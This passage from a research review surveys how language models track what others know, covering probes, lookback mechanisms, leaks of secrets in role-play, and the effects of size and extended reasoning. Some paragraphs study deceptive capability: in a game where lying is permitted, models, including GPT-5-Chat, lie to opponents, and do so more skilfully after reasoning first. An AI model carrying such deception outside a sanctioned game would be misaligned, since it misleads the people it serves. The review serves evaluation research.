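Ackerman also gave the list to the seven weakest models still available, and six did not consistently improve. On average they rose from 43 to 50 percent on true or false beliefs, which is still chance. Yet each model correctly answered at least 175 of 180 simple comprehension questions, and they correctly answered 86 percent of the direct questions about the teammate's knowledge. They could identify who knew what but could not work out which move to make. This looks like a failure to hold back, so an evaluator has to check which way the wrong moves go. A model that cannot hold back will tell too often, while one that does not understand the game will make mistakes in every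 direction.

GPT-4o Mini, in the same group, showed the first fault most clearly. When asked what B believed, it answered correctly 16 percent of the time, and every wrong answer named the container's actual contents.

### More changes of belief, more mistakes

A model could get some of these scenarios right without tracking beliefs, by reacting to cues such as whether somebody has left. Ackerman looked for signs of tracking by making the stories harder in two ways. One set of scenarios added events that changed nobody's knowledge, and the other added changes in what the players knew or believed. For example, while B is outside, someone takes an object out of the bag, making B's belief false, and later puts it back, making the belief true again. Ackerman compared the second set with scenarios that had as many events but fewer of these changes.

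Extra events had small and inconsistent effects on the non-thinking models, but extra changes of belief lowered their scores on judging the teammate's knowledge and beliefs. Ackerman reads this as a sign that the models were updating some record of each player's beliefs and had limited room for it, much as people lose track when they have too much to keep in mind. The difference also makes it less likely that the models were merely confused by long stories.

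A model could produce the same result with a cruder method, such as telling B the answer whenever an object has moved in B's absence. This would be right for most simple stories but wrong when the object comes back, so the model's score would fall as changes of belief accumulate. The load experiment shows that the models respond to the events that matter for belief, but not how complete their record is.

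### Telling when silence is right

The most common bad move by non-thinking models was to tell the answer to the player who was about to need it. In one scenario, B left after watching C put an orange in the bag, and nobody touched the bag afterwards. Claude Opus 4.6 still told B about the orange and lost half a point for doing so. Models also told opponents the truth, which loses the model's team half a point and gives the other team a full point.

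Once the list included what teammate B believed, the same models almost stopped telling B things needlessly. This suggests that, with teammates, the models had been able to hold back but had not used what they could have worked out about B.

Even with a list of who knew what, the models still chose correctly only 77 percent of the time on the teammate-or-opponent task. GPT-4o reached 99 percent and GPT-5.2 95, while Claude Sonnet 4 managed 55. Since the models had this information, their errors must have had another cause. They may have lost track of who was on which side, or they may have been too strongly inclined to give a helpful answer. Ackerman's totals do not distinguish between these explanations.

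Holtzman and West's secret-word stories are better evidence for the third fault, because the instruction named the word to withhold and the models had nothing to work out. In role-play, the leaks are probably a mixture of the second and third faults. Zhang's models leaked about as much when they had correctly stated what a character could perceive, so the first fault cannot explain those leaks. The four models that almost stopped leaking once they had listed what the character knew had mostly been failing to use that information, which is the second fault. The reply in which a character could not understand a word but mentioned the parking lot contained both the character's limit and the secret, so it shows the third fault, a failure to hold back.

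### What a probe can show

In all of these tests, researchers infer a hidden step from what the model writes. They can also examine the numbers the model computes on the way to its answer, usually with a *probe*, a small classifier trained to predict some fact from those numbers.

Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024), in *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, used probes to test whether a model represents a character's belief separately from the truth. In one story, a barista named Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker swaps it for almond milk without Noor seeing. They followed the story with a statement such as "The milk pitcher contains oat milk", which Noor believes but is false. They ran the text through Mistral-7B, a small open model, and recorded the output of each *attention head*, a component that carries information from earlier tokens to later ones.

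For each head they trained two probes, one to say whether the statement was true and one to say whether Noor would think it true. If **x** is the list of numbers from the head, the probe's estimate is

P(true) = σ(**w** · **x** + *b*),

where training sets the weights **w** and the constant *b*, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. Many heads gave away the real state of affairs. Most heads revealed nothing about Noor's belief, but a group in the middle layers (the stages of computation between input and output) gave it with more than 80 percent accuracy.

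Mistral-7B nevertheless did badly when asked about such beliefs, choosing correctly in 95 percent of true-belief stories but 33 percent of false-belief ones. The network contained a record of Noor's view, but its answers mostly followed reality. This looks like the second fault, observed in the network's internal activity.

A successful probe shows only that a simple classifier can recover the fact from the model's activations. The probe may succeed partly by memorising the labels. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019) proposes checking for this by training the same kind of probe on labels assigned to words at random. If a probe scores 90 percent on the real labels and 85 on the random ones, most of its success comes from memorising, and only the five-point difference is evidence about the model. A probe for Noor's belief might also detect something that merely accompanies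 the belief, such as the words "does not see". Even when the activations do contain the fact, the model may never use it.

Zhu and colleagues addressed the last problem by pushing the outputs of selected heads in the direction that the probes linked with "the character thinks so, but it is false". Accuracy rose from 33 to 66 percent on false-belief stories and fell from 95 to 85 percent on true-belief stories. Pushing in a random direction had no effect, and neither did pushing towards "the character thinks so" alone, which Zhu and colleagues attributed to the stronger signal for reality masking it. The first direction also raised false-belief accuracy from 30 to 40 percent when the model had to predict what characters would do. The experiment shows that these outputs can influence the answer. It leaves open whether the unmodified model uses them in the same way, and how it works out a character's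 belief.

### How a model looks up a belief

Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, traced that process in Llama-3-70B and found similar results in two other open models. In their stories, two people in a restaurant each fill an opaque container with a drink, such as beer for Bob and coffee for Carla. The model must then say what one of them believes a container holds, or "unknown" if that person could not see it being filled.

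According to Prakash and colleagues, the model tags each person, container and drink as the first or second of its kind. At the word "beer", it stores the tags for Bob and his container along with the drink's own tag. A question about Bob and his container brings up the same two tags, and the model uses them to find the matching drink. It first retrieves only the drink's tag, "the first drink", and then the word "beer" a few layers later. They call each such step a *lookback*.

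Their main evidence comes from copying activations from one run of the model into another. In one experiment, the right answer for the first story was "coffee", its second drink. The second story had new drinks in a different order, and its right answer was "tea", its first drink. When the researchers copied the final token's activations from a late layer of the second run into the first, the answer became "tea". When they copied them from somewhat earlier layers, it became "beer", which was not the answer to either question. The account predicts this, because the earlier layers hold "the first drink" rather than a particular word, and the first drink in the first story was beer.

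If the story adds that Bob can observe Carla's actions, the model makes another lookup. It gives that sentence its own tag, and later tokens use the tag to bring information about Carla into the answer about Bob. When the activations for this sentence were copied from a story where Bob could see Carla's actions into one where he couldn't, the model's answer changed from "unknown" to the drink.

This is much stronger evidence than a probe, because it predicts specific wrong answers and then produces them. But it covers only 80 short stories per experiment, most of them involving little more than two people and two drinks. The model answered all of them correctly, so the evidence describes the separation when it works. It also suggests that a direct question helps because the lookup starts from a person named in the question. When a user asks what to do next, or a companion asks what the mechanics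 said, nothing in the question points to the observer's limits, and the model may never start the lookup. Nobody has tested this explanation on Ackerman's game or Zhang's scenes.

*Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026) argues that answers about a character's belief and answers about the facts pass through the same place in the network, and that a separate step, at the question, selects which one to read. It also notes that a belief stated outright in the text reaches that place without any lookback. On this view, a model that answers from reality when asked about Sally's belief would be selecting the wrong answer rather than failing to represent her belief.

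Wang, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanist*, found that in Pythia-1B, a very small model, the true answer competes with the answer that matches another person's belief. Their study came from an AI system that designs and runs its own experiments on other models. The system gave Pythia-1B a fact and a person who believes otherwise, such as James, who thinks the 2026 World Cup final is in Los Angeles when it is in New Jersey. Pythia-1B then had to say either what is true or what James believes. The table shows how the share of correct answers changed when the system switched off particular attention heads.

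| Heads switched off | What is true | What the person believes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| One head used for others' beliefs | 0.71 | 0.34 |
| Three heads used for the facts | 0.21 | 1.00 |

The model's general ability to predict text hardly changed in either case. With the heads for facts switched off, every answer about James was right, so the model's own knowledge, carried by those heads, had been causing its mistakes about him (the curse of knowledge). James's belief can also lead the model to give a wrong answer about the facts. But the text states what James believes, so the model only has to repeat it. The experiment did not test the harder task of working out from a story that Noor missed a swap.

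### Answers from the wrong point of view

A deceiver also has to track what the observer thinks the deceiver knows, as Ruth does when she prepares for a question about the receptionist. *Beyond Belief Nesting* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested longer chains, such as where Amy thinks Ben thinks Carol thinks the cake is. It found that older tests often need much less thought than their wording suggests. If everyone saw the cake's last move together, that one event is enough to answer the question. In Hi-ToM, one of these older tests, only 2.5 percent of the four-person questions needed a different event for each person.

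You et al. wrote stories in which every step depends on a separate event. Without extended reasoning, GPT-6 Sol answered 92 percent of the questions about one person's belief correctly, 62 percent with two people in the chain, and 32.5 percent with four. Claude Opus 5.5 fell from 69.5 to 33 to 16 percent. Twenty people who could not reread the stories got 58 percent right with one person in the chain, 32 percent with two, and 7 percent with four.

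To find out where the answers came from, You et al. blocked two open models, Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3-32B, from attending to one paragraph of a story at a time and measured how much less likely each answer became. Hiding the paragraph that settled the full question made correct answers more than 100,000 times less likely. Many wrong answers were answers to a shorter version of the question, such as where Amy thinks the cake is. For these, hiding the paragraph that settled the shorter question had the largest effect in 81 percent of cases for Gemma and 90 percent for Qwen, while hiding the one that settled the full question made almost no difference. The models had processed the story well enough but retrieved the wrong person's view.

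This is a version of the first fault, because the model never works out the belief in question and reports a simpler one instead. You and colleagues separated the steps by having each model write down only who saw or heard what, and who knew about it, and having an ordinary program do the lookup. On questions that a simpler belief could not answer, Gemma's accuracy rose from about 10 to 58 percent and Qwen's from about 10 to 31 percent. In a smaller test, the program answered every question correctly when the researchers gave it correct records, so the remaining errors in that test came from the models' notes.

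The low scores of the larger models should be interpreted more cautiously. When You and colleagues offered seven possible answers instead of asking for a free reply, Claude Opus 5.5's score rose from 34 to 92 percent across all questions, while GPT-6 Sol's hardly changed. Eliminating wrong answers may explain part of the rise, but its size suggests that Opus could often find the right belief even when it did not produce it unaided. An evaluator who used only free replies would have concluded that Opus could not find the belief, when it may only have failed to produce it.

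## Comparing small and large models, and older and newer ones

Some of the failures described so far come from models that are already out of date, and others from models small enough to run on a laptop. Whether such failures persist in larger models is a separate question from whether they persist in newer ones. Meta trained the different sizes of Llama 3.1 in much the same way, for example, so comparing them shows roughly what effect size has. A new release usually brings new data and training methods too, which makes the effect of size harder to isolate. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic also do not publish the sizes of their models, so when GPT-5 outperforms GPT-4o, nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much of the gain comes from size.

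### Newer models are better at saying who knows what

FANToM shows the largest gain over time, with the best strict score rising from 12.3 in 2023 to 67.4 in 2026. The strict score exaggerates the change because it requires correct answers on all five kinds of question. If errors are independent, those two scores correspond to about 66 and 92 percent correct on each kind. The gain is real, but its size is uncertain because the rerun used a smaller sample and a different grader, and the newer model may have been trained on the test.

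Newer models also did better in Ackerman's game, where only recent ones could judge a teammate's knowledge without reasoning. The stronger and weaker models differed most in using what they knew. The seven weakest models were right 78.6 percent of the time when asked what B wrongly believed, about 21 points behind the stronger group. The gap was 47 points on the true-or-false-belief task when a list stated everyone's beliefs and the models only had to choose a move.

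*Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) compared models with people in two economic games. In the first, the player is an employee who chooses whether to work or shirk, and a computer program plays an employer who chooses whether to inspect. The program adapts to its estimate of what the player expects, so players have to consider how their choices affect that estimate. GPT-5 earned 26.6 points a round, about the same as people. Three older models, GPT-4.1 (18.5), a DeepSeek model (18.0) and Gemini 2.0 Flash (14.2), earned reliably less. In rock-paper-scissors against opponents of varying sophistication, GPT-5 did better than people.

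The older models did not necessarily lack the ability. GPT-4.1's earnings rose to 27.8 points when the prompt made it predict the employer's choice before making its own. Gemini's rose from 14.2 to 22.4 with the same prompt, but fewer than half of its predictions were right, so higher earnings do not always mean a player understands its opponent better. The games test whether a model can anticipate another player, but they contain no privileged information, so a model could do well in them and still leak a secret.

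### Size helps more when the prompt points to the problem

*Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (Trott, Taylor and colleagues, 2026), the broadest study of size, tested 41 open-weight models from five families. It used 192 short passages in which one character puts an object somewhere and another moves it, while the first character either watches or is away. Each passage stops just before naming where the first character thinks the object is or will look for it. The researchers compared the probabilities each model gave to the two places.

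In 14 of the 41 models (34 percent), these probabilities depended reliably on whether the character had watched. The researchers set a strict threshold because they ran many tests, so some of the other models may have been slightly sensitive too. Accuracy rose by about 8 points with each tenfold increase in parameters. The amount of training text made no reliable difference once size was taken into account, and neither did *instruction tuning*, the extra training that teaches a model to follow requests.

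Even so, the models averaged only 56.4 percent, where guessing would score 50. The best reached 74.5 percent, compared with 82.7 for people. It had 13 billion parameters, while some others had 32 billion. Larger models were also more sensitive to wording. When a passage ended with "John thinks the book is in the" instead of "John looks for the book in the", they favoured the old location more, whether or not John had seen the move. The word "thinks" often introduces something false, and larger models seem to have learned this association more strongly. People showed this bias about as strongly as a typical model.

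Yang and colleagues found that larger models were almost no better than smaller ones at predicting what a character like Mark, the dog owner, would do next. The table gives these scores for two model families, along with scores for locating a plot hole in a longer story, measured by overlap with the correct passage from 0 to 1.

| Model | Next action (% correct) | Plot hole, no help | Hidden fact and action highlighted | The same, plus a reminder about what characters know |
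|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51 | 0.11 | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 55 | 0.08 | 0.39 | 0.67 |
| Qwen3 8B | 49 | 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.33 |
| Qwen3 32B | 50 | 0.10 | 0.29 | 0.60 |
| Qwen3 Max | 53 | 0.07 | 0.33 | 0.69 |

With 500 next-action questions, chance could move a score by about four points in either direction, so the differences in the first column may not reflect real differences between the models. The large models were also no better than the small ones at finding plot holes without the highlights and the reminder. With them, Llama 70B scored more than twice as high as Llama 8B. The larger models could compare a character's action with what the character knew, but they seldom did so unless the prompt told them to. All the stories behind these plot-hole figures contained an error, so part of the gain may come from larger models reporting errors more readily when prompted.

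OpenAI's newer models did somewhat better on the next-action questions. GPT-4o scored 49 percent, GPT-5 scored 58 and GPT-5.4 scored 61. Llama 3.3 70B scored 54 percent, one point lower than Llama 3.1 70B, an earlier version with the same number of parameters.

In the word game by Rocca and colleagues, Gemma 4 31B was the only open model whose reasoning consistently matched the prompt. The older Gemma 3 27B is similar in size and fell short, which suggests that the new generation helped. But Gemma 4 26B, which uses only some of its parameters for each token, also fell short. A new generation may therefore help only models above a certain size, although one word game is little evidence for this.

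### Abilities that did not improve

In Ackerman's game, newer models without reasoning were no better at noticing their own ignorance. Scores on this task did not correlate with general ability or with scores on any other task. Developmental psychologists have found that children also learn to recognise their own ignorance late, after the age of five.

Some newer models did worse than the ones they replaced. In *Towards Safety Evaluations of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models*, Aoshima and Akiyama (2025) tested successive versions of Llama, Phi and Mistral models released between July 2023 and October 2024. The Llama and Mistral models all had about 7 or 8 billion parameters, so comparing them holds size nearly constant.

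Their false-belief questions came from SimpleToM, the set of stories that includes Mary and the mouldy chips. In one story, Emily puts a jar of peanut butter in her trolley, but the maker has recalled it because of an allergen not listed on the label. Emily will most likely pay for it. Other questions are about what a customer will do after a seller has hidden a defect. The score is the probability that a model gives to the correct answer out of two, so 0.5 means no preference. The table gives average scores for the Llama chat models.

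| Model | Released | Facts stated in the story | What an unaware person will do | What a deceived customer will do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | July 2023 | 0.58 | 0.34 | 0.43 |
| Llama 3 8B | April 2024 | 0.85 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | July 2024 | 0.81 | 0.31 | 0.34 |

The newer models understood the stories much better, but they were worse at predicting what people in them would do. Llama 3.1 partly reversed the decline seen in Llama 3. The Mistral models improved a little on both kinds of prediction, while the Phi models got worse at predicting what a deceived customer would do. *Post-training*, which turns a program that predicts text into an assistant, had a similar effect. In all five pairs that allowed a comparison before and after post-training, scores rose on the facts of the stories and fell on predicting what deceived customers would do.

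These are small models from 2024 or earlier, and there were only 20 fact questions, so the direction of the results matters more than the exact figures. A model that gives the right answer a probability of 0.2 strongly favors the wrong one, in which the customer acts on the hidden defect. Llama 2's score of 0.43 was closer to even, perhaps because it used less of the information in the story.

### Leaks that grow with size

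Zhang measured how often characters repeated foreign speech they could not understand, using models of different sizes from two families. In Alibaba's Qwen3.5 family, net use rose from 13.9 points at 0.8 billion parameters to 82.7 at 9 billion. In Google's Gemma-4 family, it rose from 12.8 points for the smallest model, E2B, to 69.7 for the 12-billion model. The largest Gemma model, with 31 billion parameters, scored 45.7 when the scene only listed the character's languages, and 3.1 with an explicit marker that the character had not understood.

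Holtzman and West also found that larger models reveal more, in their case about a secret word. Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters wrote stories that gave no detectable sign of their secret word, but a guesser matched the 70-billion model's stories to their words 84 percent of the time. For Gemma 3, the guesser was right 59 percent of the time at 4 billion parameters and 83 to 84 percent at 12 and 27 billion. Holtzman and West suggest that larger models pay closer attention to the instructions at the start of the input, where the secret was. Larger models can also write a greater variety of stories, so a secret can influence the choice among more equally good options. Smilga (2025), whom they cite, found that larger models are also more influenced by irrelevant details in a prompt.

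In the standard secret-word procedure, each model guesses from its own stories, so a small model may score 50 percent either because its stories don't reveal the word or because it guesses poorly. The choice of guesser affects the score. Claude Sonnet 4.6 matched its own stories to their words 70.5 percent of the time, while DeepSeek V3.2 matched the same stories 56.7 percent of the time. A 3-billion-parameter model might do much worse. To rule out poor guessing, the researchers would need one strong guesser to read the stories from every size of model.

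### Why a small model can look discreet

A model cannot leak a fact that it has not understood. If a 0.8-billion-parameter model cannot translate the mechanics' Spanish, its character will not mention the mirror, however bad the model is at keeping knowledge apart. The leak rate therefore depends on two things. Let *u* be the share of replies in which the model would use the fact if the character were allowed to know it, and *h* the share of those in which it holds the fact back when it should. Then

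leak rate = *u* × (1 − *h*).

Suppose, as a made-up example, that a small model could use the fact in 15 percent of replies and a medium one in 90 percent, and that each holds it back in a tenth of those replies. The small model would leak the fact in 13.5 percent of all replies and the medium one in 81 percent, even though they are equally bad at holding it back. A large model that could always use the fact but held it back 95 percent of the time would leak it in only 5 percent. Leaks would then rise and later fall as models grow, as they did in the Gemma-4 family.

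One of Zhang's checks supports this account. In the second experiment, three of the four models studied most closely could translate both the object and the place in only 62.5 to 75 percent of the Japanese sentences. When Zhang left out those combinations of model and language, where the models had leaked less because they understood less, net use for foreign speech rose from 47.2 to 51.0 points.

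Zhang's permitted use is a rough measure of *u*, so dividing net use by permitted use gives a rough estimate of how often a model fails to hold back. When the scene listed only the character's languages, DeepSeek-V4-Pro held back about 24 percent of what it could have revealed, Claude Sonnet 5.5 about 74 percent, and Claude Opus 5.5 about 98 percent.

The same reasoning may explain the Llama scores. A model that understands little of the peanut-butter story makes no confident prediction about what Emily will do. A model that picks up on the recall, but doesn't account for whether Emily knows about it, confidently predicts that she will tell the manager. Better comprehension would then lower scores until the model also learns to track what Emily knows.

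*Agentic Large Language Models* calls such a decline *inverse scaling*. It can happen when the wrong answer is more probable as text than the right one, because larger models are better at finding the probable answer. In one task, a model judges from the odds whether a bet was worth taking, and some of the bets have misleading results, such as a poor bet that happened to win. Accuracy is near chance for models trained with fewer than about 10²² arithmetic operations and below chance for models trained with more. Judging a bet by its result is much like calling Mary unreasonable for buying chips that only the reader knows are mouldy.

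### Training matters as well as size

DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a very large model, was among the best on FANToM's strict test. In Zhang's scenes, it correctly answered every direct question about what the character could perceive, yet it leaked about as much as the smaller open-weight models. Zhang ran it without extended reasoning, which may account for some of its leaks. Even so, its results show that a model can be large and good at saying who knows what and still leak. The low leak rates of some proprietary models must come from their training or their use of reasoning. Zhang tested no older proprietary models, so we can't tell from the study when these models began to leak less.

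Training can make up for a large difference in model size on direct questions too. *Learning Perception to Action Rules through Reinforcement Learning for Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (2026) trained three sizes of Llama with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. The table shows the percentage of questions the models got right on four theory-of-mind tests.

| Test | 1B, before | 1B, after | 8B, before | 8B, after |
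|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiToM | 10.0 | 41.7 | 33.9 | 65.6 |
| ToMi | 44.0 | 79.5 | 55.4 | 85.6 |
| BigToM | 28.3 | 89.8 | 83.1 | 94.5 |
| OpenToM | 47.4 | 53.6 | 56.7 | 93.0 |

The trained 1-billion-parameter model beat an untrained model eight times its size on three of the four tests. The larger model did better when both had the same training. These tests ask about characters, so the gains do not show that the trained models would let less of their own knowledge into what they say when speaking for someone.

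The evidence suggests that a larger model is better able to work out what an observer knows, but may not do so unless something prompts it. It also has more information to leak. Whether it holds that information back depends heavily on its training, so a new release can leak less without being larger, or keep leaking despite being very large. Progress is also uneven, as GPT-5.5's mixed results on *CHARM*'s role-play questions showed.

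### How to measure a trend

To measure the effect of size, an evaluator should compare several models from one family that were released together. Two sizes are not enough if leaks can rise and then fall as size increases. Someone who compared only the smallest and largest Gemma-4 models would have seen an increase from 12.8 to 45.7 points and missed the peak of 69.7. To measure the effect of newer training, the evaluator should keep size fixed and compare successive versions. With proprietary models, the evaluator can only measure the combined effect of size and training.

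Every model should also get the same questions, instructions, limit on reasoning and grader. Running a new test on old models is safer than running an old test on new ones, because the new models may have trained on the old test. But companies often withdraw old models. Trott and colleagues could not rerun their 2023 study on its original model because OpenAI had retired it, which is one reason they chose models that anyone can download.

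Permitted use and prompt format also affect trends. Changing only the layout of the scene's data altered Gemma-4-31B's leak rate so much that testing with a single format could make a new model look better or worse than its predecessor mostly because of that format.

Trends in what models choose to do also differ from trends in what they can do. In Ackerman's game, where players may lie, the most recent models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google told fewer lies than those companies' earlier models, possibly because developers now train them more carefully to have a certain character. The newer models could still be better at lying, even though they lie less often.

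## Comparing the same models with and without extended reasoning

Many recent models can write out their reasoning before answering, and users can often turn this off or limit it. An evaluator can therefore ask the same model the same question with and without extended reasoning, which isolates the effect of the reasoning better than comparing an old release with a new one.

Companies teach models to use such notes through reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming. The model writes out its working, gives an answer and receives a reward if the answer is right. Training then strengthens the ways of working that tend to produce right answers, without anyone prescribing the steps.

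Written reasoning could help a model keep track of who knows what, because the model can read its earlier conclusions as input. A model that answers at once has to work out what B saw and choose its move in the same pass. If it first writes that B was in the room when the orange went into the bag, it can use that sentence like any other fact. In Ackerman's game, non-thinking models chose far better when given a list of what each player believed, and a model that reasons first can write such a list itself.

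### Where notes help

With extended reasoning, the best models in Ackerman's game played almost perfectly. Even older models judged other players' knowledge well. Several recent models matched people at noticing their own ignorance, a task that every model without extended reasoning had failed.

In one scene, an apple goes into a box and the model then leaves the room. With notes, GPT-5 considered that the three players still there might have moved things, and asked its teammate instead of passing. In a scene where an orange goes into a bag, Claude Opus 4.6 with notes reread the story, found that B had watched the orange go in, and passed instead of telling B. Most of the improvement in the game came from withholding answers that a teammate did not need or that would help an opponent.

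Models were also better at lying when they could write notes first. A player can give up half a point to tell an opponent something false, which is worthwhile only if the opponent would otherwise answer correctly. In one scene where lying was worthwhile, GPT-5-Chat chose to pass when it had to reply at once. Prompted to reason first, it worked out that C knew about the apple in the bag and told C that the bag held a brick. When Ackerman gave seven non-thinking models the list of beliefs, their score for well-judged lies rose only from 14.8 to 28.6 percent, so besides helping models track beliefs, the notes probably helped them see that a lie would be worthwhile.

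In the scenes about the model's own ignorance, models tended to play better when their notes called their character "I" rather than "you". But notes that used "I" very heavily tended to include firm claims that the model knew the answer. Extra events in a story had little effect on non-thinking models but sometimes led thinking models to reason their way into a mistake.

Notes also stopped leaks in some of Zhang's role-play scenes. High reasoning effort cut Claude Sonnet 5.5's leaks of foreign speech from 26 points to 3, and the model still reported everything its character had understood. Qwen3.8-27B's leaks of unheard speech fell from 73 points to 18, while its permitted use rose from 61 to 100 percent. If the models had only become more reluctant to talk, their permitted use would have fallen too.

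### Where notes make little difference

Zhang compared seven open-weight models with reasoning on and off. Average net use barely changed for speech the character could not understand (up 0.8 points). It fell by 8.5 points for unheard speech, almost entirely because of Qwen3.8-27B.

GLM-4.7-Flash got worse, going from 63 to 89 points for foreign speech. In one case it wrote in its notes that two people were gossiping "in a language he doesn't understand", but its reply then gave the wallet's location. Between 8 and 10 percent of its replies ran out of space, too few to explain a rise of 26 points.

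Longer reasoning barely improved predictions about characters like Mark, the dog owner. GPT-5 scored 57, 58 and 58 percent at low, medium and high reasoning effort in the test by Yang and colleagues. The table shows the percentage of correct predictions for five pairs of open-weight models.

| Model | Short reasoning | Extended reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 50 | 49 |
| Qwen3 32B | 49 | 50 |
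| Kimi K2.5 | 56 | 57 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 47 | 55 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 50 | 57 |

Yang and colleagues see no clear improvement here. DeepSeek's gains of 7 and 8 points are probably not due to chance, but it still scored far below people, who got 92 percent. The comparison may also understate the value of written reasoning, because every model had to write some, even in the left-hand column, so it only shows what longer reasoning adds to shorter reasoning.

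Reminding models to focus on what the character knew helped more than any amount of extra reasoning. DeepSeek-R1 wrote about 2,100 tokens of reasoning on one story with no benefit. Long reasoning seems to help only if something directs the model's reasoning to what the character knows.

Gong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question*, argue that long reasoning does harm. They compared reasoning models with ordinary ones from the same families on three theory-of-mind tests. The reasoning models won every comparison on one test, lost every comparison on another and had mixed results on Hi-ToM, which asks about chains of beliefs. On Hi-ToM, OpenAI's o3 scored 83.8 percent at its lowest reasoning effort and 69.3 percent at its highest. Qwen3-8B with reasoning scored 48.1 percent with no limit on its reasoning and 70.6 percent when the researchers stopped it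 after 1,500 tokens and made it answer.

A limit on reply length could explain part of this. Gong and colleagues capped replies at 2,048 tokens where they could, which is very roughly 8,000 to 10,000 characters of English. DeepSeek-R1's wrong answers on Hi-ToM clustered at that length. The model may often have reached the cap before answering, in which case stopping its reasoning earlier would help simply by forcing an answer. The study shows that models can waste their reasoning, but it is weaker evidence that longer reasoning makes them worse at understanding beliefs.

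### Treating people who know as if they did not

Extended reasoning can also make a model attribute ignorance to observers too often. The clearest evidence is in *Hypothesis-Driven Theory-of-Mind Reasoning for Large Language Models* (Kim, Sclar and colleagues, 2025), which used 600 questions from a reworded version of ToMi, a set of Sally-Anne stories. The character is wrong about where an object is in some questions and right in others. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

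| Model | Character is wrong | Character is right | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.5 | 80.5 | 59.5 |
| GPT-4o, told to think step by step | 76.0 | 58.0 | 67.0 |
| o1-preview | 100.0 | 36.0 | 68.0 |
| o1, low effort | 98.5 | 37.0 | 67.8 |
| o1, high effort | 97.0 | 49.0 | 73.0 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 62.5 | 65.5 | 64.0 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 99.5 | 28.5 | 64.0 |

OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, recognized every false belief, but it got 64 percent of the other stories wrong, presumably by assuming that characters didn't know where the object was when they did. GPT-4o tended instead to name the object's real location.

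A test made up entirely of false-belief stories would have shown only a rise from 38.5 to 100 percent. A program that always named the object's old location would also score 100 percent on that test.

The figures allow a rough separation of a model's ability to detect mistaken beliefs from its tendency to assume them. If every wrong answer about a well-informed character treated that character as mistaken, then GPT-4o treated 38.5 percent of the mistaken characters as mistaken and 19.5 percent of the well-informed ones, a difference of 19 points. For o1-preview the difference was 36 points (100 against 64 percent), so it was better than GPT-4o at telling the two kinds of story apart, but by less than its perfect score on the mistaken characters suggests. For o3-mini the difference was 28 points at both low and high effort. More effort made it more likely to treat characters as mistaken, but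 no better at telling which ones were.

Not all models show this bias. *CogBattery* (2026) tested 54 models, most of which answered directly. The models scored 89 percent on true-belief stories and 77 percent on false-belief ones, while people scored about 98 percent on both.

One possible cause is that the models recognise the type of puzzle. In *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn wrote new versions of Ullman's altered stories. In one of them, Adu leaves a flower on top of a chest, and Lin moves it to a suitcase while Adu is out. The researchers meant the flower to be in plain view when Adu returns. In its reasoning, Claude called the story "a classic false belief task" and predicted that Adu would look on the chest. All five model versions they tested failed this story, including Claude with thinking off, so reasoning neither caused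 the error nor corrected it.

The models in Kim and colleagues' table date from 2024 and early 2025. Some newer models still show this caution. GPT-5.5, for example, left people out of FANToM's lists of who knew something. But the best thinking models in Ackerman's game were nearly perfect on a task where the teammate was right half the time, so extended reasoning does not have to cause this error.

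### Robustness or a new ability

De Haan and colleagues argue that reasoning makes models more reliable at something they could already do. They draw on an earlier finding that reasoning training helps models reach correct answers more efficiently on problems the original model could already solve, but does not enable them to solve new ones.

One experiment compared Claude with thinking on and off. Both versions did about equally well on standard psychological tests, but on 14 questions about altered stories Claude earned 71 percent of the points with thinking and 50 percent without. In one story, Jake puts toys in a shoe box and then labels it "nike shoes" himself. With thinking off, Claude answered that Jake believed the label. When asked why, it changed its answer and pointed out that Jake had packed the box. Claude evidently had what it needed to answer correctly but did not always use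 it.

Fourteen questions is a small sample, and Claude with thinking switched off is not the same as the model before reasoning training, as de Haan and colleagues acknowledge. Kim and colleagues' results offer some further support. On FANToM's strict score, GPT-4o rose from 11.1 to 40.7 when prompted to think step by step, while o1 at high effort scored 37.9. GPT-4o had no special reasoning training, so much of the benefit seems to come from writing out reasoning at all.

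The results of Ackerman's test of whether a model can notice its own ignorance fit this account least well. Non-thinking models failed the test even when asked directly, so models that must answer at once seem to lack an ability that they gain by writing notes. The two accounts are compatible if "ability" includes what a model can do with notes, since the models already had the skill needed for each written step.

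Extended reasoning does not always make models robust, though. *The Decrypto Benchmark for Multi-Agent Reasoning and Theory of Mind* (Lupu, Willi and Foerster, 2025) uses a word game in which Alice and Bob share four secret keywords in a fixed order, such as "star", "jazz", "thunder" and "plane". Each turn, Alice receives a code such as 2-3-4 and gives one hint per digit, perhaps "bass", "Zeus" and "takeoff". The hints should let Bob work out the code, but not Eve, who hears them without knowing the keywords. Eve also sees the hints and codes from earlier turns, so her guesses improve as the game goes on.

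After Alice had given her hints, the researchers asked the model playing her to predict Eve's guess. Eve guessed the code correctly on about 52 percent of turns, but every model except Llama 3.1-70B almost always predicted that she would. They did this even on the first turn, when Eve can only guess at random among 24 possible codes. Stressing in the prompt that Eve did not know the keywords made no difference. This is the curse of knowledge, and it also makes little strategic sense, because an Alice who expects Eve to succeed should choose different hints.

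Lupu and colleagues found that newer reasoning models, including o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking, did significantly worse on their theory-of-mind tasks than the older Llama. This comparison does not isolate the effect of reasoning, because the models differ in many other ways. Claude 3.7 with extended thinking was the best of the models at playing Bob for a human Alice. Llama was less accurate than the others at predicting Eve's exact guess, partly because a model that always predicts Eve will succeed is right on about half the turns.

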